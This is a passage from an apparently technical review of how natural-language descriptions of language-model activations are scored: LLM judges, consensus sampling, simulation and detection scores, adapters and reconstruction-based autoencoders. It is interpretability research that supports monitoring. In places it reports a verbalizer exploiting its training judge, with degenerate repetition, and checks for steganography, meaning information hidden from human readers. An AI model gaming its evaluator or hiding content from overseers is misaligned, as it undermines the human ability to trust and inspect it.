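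The improvement is partly circular, because the post measures success with the same string search that supplied the reward. A description with a single safe name would get a full score, and the post doesn't report the number of names before and after. But ten LLM judges preferred descriptions from the new version 84% of the time, so the change probably improved more than the string-search score.

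### Checking the judge

In the NLA work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of the researchers hand-graded 186 descriptions and agreed with an automated grader 97% of the time. This is the work's most precise figure for a judge's reliability, but that grader decided only whether a description referred to a test or benchmark. The figure can't be assumed to hold for the Haiku judge behind the results on themes and details, which had the different task of comparing claims with a text. The researchers report only that the Haiku judge is generally reliable and sometimes miscategorises claims.

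Even for the grader they tested, the figure depends on how common each verdict was. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If the people and the grader each marked half the descriptions as referring to a test, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. If each marked only 5%, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance, and the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.68.

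Agreement also varies with what the judge assesses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared people with LLM judges on explanations of model components. Kappa was 0.86 for the accuracy metric and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to validate the explanation was sound. The people also agreed less with each other about the plans, so the lower kappa is partly due to the question being harder to judge.

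Judges have more trouble without a reference text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), several judges assessed 200 pieces of prose that people had already annotated for hallucinations. The judges had no reference text, and all agreed poorly with the annotations. A judge of NLA descriptions can check most claims against the input text, so its task is easier. The poor agreement is more relevant to claims about a model's internal state, for which no reference exists.

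Adjusting a rubric to fit human grades is sensible, but the grader's agreement with those same grades can't show how well it handles new reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjusted a grader this way for a different task, in which an AI agent investigated a model's hidden motives. They hand-graded 22 reports, revised the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched their own, and then froze the instructions before grading all the runs.

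A judge's errors matter more when the same judge is used for training and testing, because a verbalizer can learn to exploit them. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge candidate reconstructions during training and to score the finished AVPO models. When Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed texts from its own states, four rounds of this training raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Some of the improvement seems real, because the trained model also identified the intent of harmful requests more often (77% against 64%) with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. But on the clinical summaries, its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model with no information about the patient.

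Bauer and colleagues had less success with judge-based training. They found it hard to get a judge to distinguish good oracle answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. Training on the judge's verdicts improved some test scores and lowered others. They recommend reading a sample of the outputs by hand.

Scores may also change for reasons unrelated to the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their NLAs and found that simple rewordings of the question changed scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, one version of the question was why the assistant had given its answer, and another was whether it had done so out of ethical concern. Comparing oracles therefore requires using the same questions as well as the same judge.

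### Agreement as a sign of truth

Another way to assess a claim without a judge is to check whether the verbalizer repeats it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

This makes sense if the states at neighbouring tokens share much of their content while invented details vary from one description to the next. But themes are more likely to be true than details and easier to repeat, so recurrence may partly reflect vagueness. Relying on recurrence can also lead a reader to dismiss accurate claims about information that appears only briefly, such as the secret words in the Taboo models.

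Consensus sampling looks for agreement among several answers about the same states. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter and 94.3% of the time on the items the filter kept, but the filter kept only 19.4% of items. Out of 1,000 items, about 183 correct answers would remain, compared with about 466 without the filter. The filter therefore removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also roughly three-fifths of the correct ones.

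Agreement doesn't help when the verbalizer makes the same mistake every time. In one early test, an oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whatever the correct answer. Similarly, if a verbalizer recovers "Dallas" and "Paris" from a state and adds "Texas" from its own knowledge, it will probably do so in most samples. The agreement would show that the verbalizer makes this inference reliably, even if the target model never made it.

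Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied whether the level of agreement can be read as a probability. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

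$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in band $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the band's accuracy and average confidence. An error of 0 is perfect. They also calculated an AUC for how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

Four oracles were each tested on 6,000 combinations of secret word, prompt and question. One measure of confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that gave the most common word. Another was the number from 0 to 100 that the oracle gave when asked for its confidence.

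| Model behind the oracle | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The stated confidence was almost useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong. Agreement was much more informative, but it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The table uses a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, the Qwen3-8B oracle's accuracy was nearly the same, but its answers varied less and its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.33. Agreement of 80% therefore means an 80% chance of being right only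 at a suitable temperature.

Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a temperature. Nobody has even five known answers for an ordinary hidden state, and a temperature that works for secret words may not work for other questions. It is also harder to tell whether two samples agree when the descriptions are long. Each answer in this study could be reduced to one word, but matching "a drive to Texas" with "a journey to the Paris north-east of Dallas" would require another judge.

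Accuracy rose further, to between 53% and 65%, when Torrielli and colleagues gave the oracles the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities the oracles assigned to each. Most wrong answers in free text had been generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than any of the candidates. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle ranked the correct word first once it had the list. A judge that graded only the written answers would have underestimated how much the oracle could extract from the states. But this method needs a list that contains the right answer, which someone looking for a model's unknown objective won't have.

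## Simulation-style scoring: predicting activations from the description

Simulation-style scoring compares a description with measured activations, while an LLM judge compares it with a text. An accurate description of part of a model should let someone who has only that description predict when the part becomes active. Researchers developed these scores for neurons, which are single units in a layer's MLP, and later applied them to the features of sparse autoencoders. The activation of a neuron or feature is one number per token that measures how strongly it responds there, whereas a hidden state is a vector.

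### Guessing a neuron's activations

The approach comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL and to score the labels. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large set of texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the texts on which the neuron is most active, and have it write a short label.
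3. Give the label and an evaluation text to a simulator, another copy of GPT-4, which guesses the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

Suppose that GPT-4 has labelled a neuron "the city of Dallas" and the simulator makes these guesses:

| Token | We | left | Dallas | for | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
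| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

Both averages are 2, so $r = 52/\sqrt{48 \times 62} \approx 0.95$. The label omits the neuron's response to Austin, but that response is weak, so the omission lowers the score only slightly. The score also doesn't depend on the overall size of the guesses, so doubling them all would leave it at 0.95.

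Real scores were mostly far lower. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short label fits them, so a low score doesn't show that GPT-4 chose its words badly. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to label, instead of using its neurons, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. The search optimised the score itself, so some increase was to be expected.

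Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may also reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. A capable simulator might guess from the label "Dallas" that the neuron also responds to Austin, and the label would get credit for information it doesn't contain.

Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, which *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) calls the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, then measures how much the model's predictions change. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

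### Two cheaper tests

The choice of evaluation texts can hide a bad label. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the label is "the word 'stop'", and the simulator marks every "stop" in a 1,000-token sample where 10 tokens activate the feature. The correlation between simulated and actual activations is about 0.91 if the sample contains only two other uses of "stop", but about 0.40 if it contains 50 other uses.

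Evaluation samples tend to resemble the first case. A sparse autoencoder feature is active so rarely that researchers usually combine the texts that activate it most with some random ones, and few random texts contain "stop". EleutherAI therefore describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that a label gains from covering the cases where the feature is active and loses little by covering others.

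Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a label should work as a classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a mixture of both kinds of text, and predicts which texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible or predict how strong the activation is. One of their tests used 100 activating texts for each feature, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 non-activating texts.

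Detection is much cheaper than simulation because the model gives one answer per text instead of one per token. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation. But across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.44 between the two scores. Simulation scores correlated more strongly, at 0.70, with those from fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text fit the label.

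Generation scoring instead uses a language model to write new texts from the label. Researchers then run the target model on these texts to see whether the feature becomes active. This method does not require texts already known to activate the feature. However, a failure may come from the model that writes the texts rather than from the label. EleutherAI found that many labels produced no activating texts, and could not tell whether the labels lacked necessary context or the writing model had used them poorly.

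### Adapters for a frozen model

All the labels so far came from a model that had read texts on which the neuron or feature was active. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, applied the same scores to descriptions that a model produces from a vector alone. As in SelfIE, they insert the vector in place of a word in a prompt, here one that asks for the word's meaning, and the model continues the sentence. The verbalizer is the target model itself, and its weights stay frozen. Training changes only an adapter, a small function that transforms the vector before insertion. The simplest version is

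$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector as long as $h$. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. A larger version adds a term $UV^\top h$, in which $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices, so that the adapter can treat some directions differently from others.

Pepper and colleagues train the adapter on vectors that already have labels, in this case the directions of sparse autoencoder features. They insert a feature's direction and adjust the adapter to make the feature's existing label more probable. They then test it on features left out of training.

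Choosing how strongly to insert a vector remains difficult because the best strength varies between vectors and the model writes fluently even at the wrong strengths. Pepper and colleagues therefore generate six candidate descriptions per vector, each at a different strength. They compare these with the original label repeated six times, and with the original label plus five paraphrases by a language model.

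They score all six candidates, select the best, then score it again with a new random seed and use only the second score. Rescoring matters because generation scores vary by chance. Suppose that the texts written from a label activate the feature half the time, and that each score uses ten texts. Among six identical copies of this label, the best score would average about 70%, which overstates the label's true rate by about 20 points.

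The table shows the results for two models. The hit rate is the share of generated texts that activate the feature at least once, and the detection score is $F_1$, which combines precision and recall.

| Source of the six candidates | Hit rate, Llama 3.3 70B | Detection, Llama 3.3 70B | Hit rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Detection, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 | 44.6% | 0.722 |
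| Simplest adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Original label, six times | 50.0% | 0.673 | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 | 41.1% | 0.712 |
| No training | 48.1% | 0.538 | 30.1% | 0.577 |

On the 70B model, the adapter's descriptions activate the right feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels it learned from. This comparison favours the adapter, because selecting among six identical labels cannot improve the result. With five paraphrases, the original labels reach 60%, so about half of the 20-point gap may come from selection. On the 8B model, the larger adapter and the original labels both score 0.722 in detection. On a third model, Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter has a hit rate of 38.9%, compared with 39.1% for the paraphrases. The adapters do better than no training in nearly every comparison, but their advantage over good labels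 depends on the model and the score.

An adapter can surpass its own training labels. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than any one point. One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated the feature. Texts written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it every time. They chose this example for its contrast, but found 30 features among 4,541 for which the original label and its paraphrases never succeeded in ten attempts while one of the adapter's descriptions always did.

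How well an adapter imitates the labels is a much poorer guide to accuracy. The vector $b$, which is the same for every input, accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a vector of zeros, one adapter still wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Much of what an adapter learns is evidently how labels usually sound. Generation scoring can expose such empty descriptions, because texts written from them will seldom activate the feature.

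Any activation counts toward the hit rate, however weak, so unrelated labels would get a high hit rate if the feature is active in many conversations. An earlier version of generation scoring by Singh and colleagues, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, reduces this problem by subtracting the average activation on unrelated texts.

### Finding the right topic among 50,000

Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. To make each vector, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas", saved the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted the average state over all topics. The adapter for these vectors has a more flexible form, $f(h) = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a full matrix.

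A topic has no activation to predict, so they scored the descriptions by embedding retrieval. An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Pepper and colleagues embedded each topic's title together with its reference descriptions, embedded the description decoded from the hidden state, and ranked all the topics by similarity to it. If $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct topic for test case $i$ out of $n$, then

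$$\mathrm{recall@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \mathrm{rank}_i \le k\,\}\bigr|.$$

Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the correct topic is ranked first. Random guessing would give 0.002%. The adapter reached 93.7% and the untrained method 1.3%.

These figures count the best rank among six candidates, and identifying that candidate requires knowing the right topic. The separate seeds used for features would not help, since the ranking involves no randomness. With one description per vector, recall@1 was 82.9% for the adapter and 0.04% without training. The adapter's lead is as clear as before, and 82.9% is closer to what a user would experience.

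The result also depends on training the adapter on the same kind of vector it is tested on. Adapters trained on sparse autoencoder features reached at most 8.7% on topics, even with six candidates. Because every prompt names or describes its topic, a verbalizer could also succeed by text inversion. For example, given a state from a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", the adapter's descriptions used the term "backpropagation", which anyone who knew the subject could infer from the prompt.

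Recall@k measures whether a description identifies the right subject among the alternatives, which a description can do even if it contains false claims. For example, "the poet Heinrich Heine, born in Berlin" would probably still rank Heine first, although he was born in Düsseldorf.

### Broad labels and narrow labels

The feature for "stop" shows why detection and generation can favour different labels. Suppose the detection test has 50 activating texts, half with "don't stop" and half with "won't stop", and 50 random texts, one of which mentions a bus stop. Suppose also that three in ten texts written from the label "the word 'stop'" put "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

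| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection ($F_1$) | Generation (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 30% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 100% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The broad label scores well in detection because the random texts hardly test it. Generation also gives the narrow label a high score, since every text written from it activates the feature and the score doesn't account for the half that the label misses. Harder counterexamples would make detection stricter. If 25 of the 50 non-activating texts contained "stop", the broad label's $F_1$ would fall to 0.80. EleutherAI suggests looking for such counterexamples among texts that activate similar features.

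Pepper and colleagues observed the same split among their candidate descriptions. For one feature of the 70B model, the best description for detection was "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", with an $F_1$ of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero. The best for generation was "Windows operating system release history and timeline", with a hit rate of 100% and an $F_1$ of zero. They suggest that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of related ones that do so less reliably. Detection favours a label that covers some of the periphery, while generation favours one that describes the core.

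This was among the most extreme disagreements, but it affects how to read all the adapter results. Pepper and colleagues selected a separate description for each score, so the 69.7% and 0.747 in the first row of their results come from different sets of descriptions. They see the variety as an advantage because users can choose the description that suits their purpose. Someone who wants a single accurate description would need to know how the same text performs on both tests.

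Generation can also give high scores to text that is hardly a description. For another feature, the winning candidate was "My existence or presence is", with a hit rate of 100%. The same model produced this fragment and wrote the test conversations. The fragment evidently works as a prompt for that model, but a human reader would learn little about the feature from it.

### Labels that name a correlate

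Even a label that scores well on all these tests may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to Texas, and most of the test texts about Texas describe road trips. The label "driving" would predict the activations well on that test set but fail on a text about driving in France. Generation scoring offers some protection, because a model asked to write about driving may set the text outside Texas. OpenAI warns in its summary that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

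*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later checked the GPT-2 XL labels and found the concern justified. It tested whether each neuron was active on all the strings that refer to the concept in its label and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron affected the model's use of that concept. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

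Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, and calculate how much more probable the label $z$ becomes to a second model that reads the result:

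$$S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without})\bigr].$$

This score identified many features that the tests based on activating texts had failed to explain.

The metric used to compare predictions with activations can itself be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied two simple sanity checks to a range of common metrics. Many failed because their scores stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels.

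### Judging a feature without a label

A low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test whether a feature has a clear meaning without using a label. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that does not. On 105 features, people succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The people were the researchers themselves, so less experienced readers might do worse.

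This test involves no description, so it can't show that one is accurate, but it can help explain a bad score. If people easily find the intruder for a feature whose label scores badly in detection, the label is probably at fault. If they can't find it, a better label may not exist.

### From a feature to a whole hidden state

All these tests of labels require a neuron or direction whose activation researchers can measure on many texts. The state $h_8^{16}$ at "Paris" in the sentence about the drive from Dallas is instead a single vector, computed once, that mixes many features. Researchers can't use a description such as "a drive from Dallas to Paris, Texas" to predict how active this vector will be on the next text, because that text produces a different vector.

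Researchers could treat $h_8^{16}$ as a direction and measure how closely the states of other texts align with it. But a text might align because it is in English, mentions a city or describes a journey, so a high score would not show which claims in the description were right. Researchers could also split the state into sparse autoencoder features and score a label for each, but this would test the labels of individual features and miss whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Reconstruction, a related test, needs no other texts because it predicts the vector itself from the description.

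Pepper and colleagues applied an adapter to whole states, but they scored it against known answers. They used 500 prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens". Answering seems to require first identifying Plato, who appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An adapter trained on the topic vectors named the intermediate person or thing at least once for 91.0% of the prompts, compared with 56.4% without training.

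For Pepper and colleagues, "at least once" means at least once in 6,400 descriptions per prompt, ten at each of 32 layers and 20 positions. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.04% per description would be enough to reach 91%. The actual rate was higher. On the prompts where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions contained the answer, against 0.38% without training. The adapter helped considerably, but a user who read one description from a random layer and position would still seldom find the answer in it.

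The verbalizer might also have supplied Plato from its own knowledge. Linear probes are less open to this objection. Pooled over all layers and positions, they found the intermediate person or thing for 85.6% of the prompts, which makes it more likely that many of the states encoded it.

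## Scoring by rebuilding the hidden state from its description

Reconstruction tests a description of a whole hidden state by giving the description to an NLA's reconstructor and measuring how closely it can rebuild the vector. If a verbalizer describes $h_8^{16}$ as "a drive from Dallas to Paris, Texas", the reconstructor has to produce several thousand numbers from those words alone. Researchers train NLAs on this task and then use the same measurement to score the finished descriptions. This measurement needs no answer key or judge, but a description can help the reconstructor without being true.

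### The objective and the score

In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the hidden state. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its own state at the end of the prompt into an estimate of the original. Each step of training goes as follows:

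1. Save a batch of hidden states from the target model as it processes ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild each state from its description, and compute the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to make smaller errors on these descriptions.
5. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions leading to small errors become more likely.

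If $h$ is a hidden state, $z$ its description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt state, both models are learning to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The size of this error means little by itself. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error from always guessing the average state $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

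Suppose each state consists of only two numbers and the test set contains two states. Both have length 1 because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every state to the same length.

| Text | Hidden state | Rebuilt state | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drive from Dallas | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| A soup recipe | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.080 | 0.36 |

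The average state is (0.8, 0) and the average error is 0.104, so the FVE is $1 - 0.104/0.36 \approx 0.71$.

Some researchers measure the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors instead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for rescaled vectors, the squared error is proportional to $1 - \cos\theta$. In the example, the rebuilt states have cosines of 0.94 and 0.96 with the originals. The FVE is lower because even the average state points in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.80. The same errors give a higher FVE on a more varied collection of texts, where the average state is a worse guess.

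The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial phase, in which they learned from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. The gains shrink over time because FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

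### Evidence in the score's favour

Reconstruction applies to any hidden state at the layer the NLA was trained on, including states whose content nobody can guess. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used it to check whether existing NLAs still worked after the target model was lightly fine-tuned, which they could do without knowing what the altered states contained. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest of their four models.

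Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared FVE with accuracy on five tests where they could predict what the hidden states should contain. In one test, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct answer or always marks an incorrect one, and the description should reveal which. As FVE rose during training, scores rose on all five tests for three Claude models, so FVE is a reasonable sign of progress within a training run.

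The relation is loose, however. During training on reconstruction, the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy on the classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the state or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. All five tests cover information that a language model could probably get from the input text, so they don't show whether FVE tracks the accuracy of claims about anything else.

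Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for steganography, where the verbalizer hides information in its descriptions that a human reader wouldn't notice, for example in the order of the snippets. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on what the words mean.

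Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One condensed each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably attribute both losses to the removal of information. The second result also suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor, because when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false. For example, if a verbalizer cannot determine whether a text is about Dallas or Houston, mentioning both might give the highest FVE.

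It is also hard to tell how much of an FVE of 0.7 comes from information beyond the most recent words of the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They ran this control because one version of their NLA, which reads the states of 12 consecutive tokens, often quoted the text, sharing runs of 11.2 consecutive tokens with it on average. That NLA scored about 0.8, so a verbalizer that only quoted the text could have achieved most of its score.

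Dingeto ran a similar control on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and got a more favourable result. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the input text scored only 0.27. But Dingeto gave the text to the NLA's reconstructor, which was trained on descriptions. Dingeto thinks this mismatch accounts for only part of the gap. The 0.64 from a reconstructor trained on text suggests it could account for a good deal of the gap, although the models and the scales differ.

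### Identifying a state without describing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the state. In early experiments without the initial training phase, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while FVE kept rising. The initial phase and a penalty for drifting from the style learned there keep the descriptions in ordinary English, but neither requires them to be true.

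Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to pick out a state, not whether it is faithful to what the state does. They imagine a description that links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and explains it as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all that the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the explanation would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would make the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new wording shifts the rebuilt vector.

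In another of their examples, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model identified Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, both phrases would score the same. Finding out what the hidden state does requires an intervention. In an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 that Šekrst and Geld describe, replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

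The argument is right about what the objective guarantees, but it leaves open how often a false claim would go undetected in practice. If states in which a model is softening bad news differ from states in which it has merely read the word "sorry", a reconstructor trained on many examples could learn the difference. A description that gave the wrong purpose would then make it produce the wrong vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that such wording can change the reconstruction, but they point out that the score rewards the change and not the truth of the words. The score would still favor true descriptions under two testable conditions, that the words keep their ordinary meanings and that a false claim changes the rebuilt state enough to be detected.

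*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the true description of a hidden state with rival descriptions, using a score that depends on the reconstruction error. Across 40 conversations, the true description scored better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. It scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions of the same state that had one, two or four claims falsified, where chance would give 50%.

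The geometry explains why. Changing one token of a description turned the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction already missed the true state by 22 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small change of direction is likely to be almost perpendicular to the existing error. The new angle $\theta'$ is then given by

$$\cos\theta' \approx \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ,$$

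which makes it about 22.06 degrees. A false word would therefore increase the angle by less than a tenth of a degree, unless it happened to push the vector directly away from the true state.

A verbalizer can also score well when nearly everything it writes is wrong. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B trained on altered initial data. In one version, the experimenters replaced Claude's guesses with implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reconstructed states nearly as accurately as NLAs that had started from plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Presumably the false statements still varied systematically with the states, so the reconstructor could learn which statements went with which states. Ordinary NLAs may be more accurate, since their initial training starts them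 off with sensible statements, but a high score can't confirm that their statements stayed sensible.

### Deleting and changing single claims

If true descriptions give better reconstructions, true claims should contribute more to reconstruction than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the Opus 4.6 NLA by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. An LLM judge labelled which claims were true of the input. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

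Šekrst and Geld interpret this to mean that true claims matter most because they tend to be closest to the state, and that a false claim gets partial credit if it comes close. They add that if the objective favoured true claims as such, the share of false ones should have fallen during training, but it stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also noted that their deletion result might suggest such a fall. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

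Another drawback of deleting a false claim is that it also removes any true information the claim contains. In the running example, "She is driving from Houston to Paris" is false, but deleting it also removes the drive and the destination, which are correct. A related false claim may help the reconstructor only because of the true information in it. Changing "Houston" to another city would keep that information and test only the false detail.

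Dingeto used this kind of edit, called a flip, on 1,517 specific claims written by the released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA. Let $\tilde r(z)$ be the reconstruction score of the description $z$ on the scale from chance to perfect. A language model rewrote the description so that only the claim $c$ changed, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and Dingeto calculated

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

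If this drop exceeded a threshold, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it. Grounding is separate from truth, since a reconstruction can depend on a false claim or be unaffected by a true one.

Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Nearly all the edits behind the 2.1% figure changed only the intended claim. When Dingeto tried a different language model as the editor, about a third of its edits changed more than the intended claim, which inflated the share of grounded claims roughly sevenfold.

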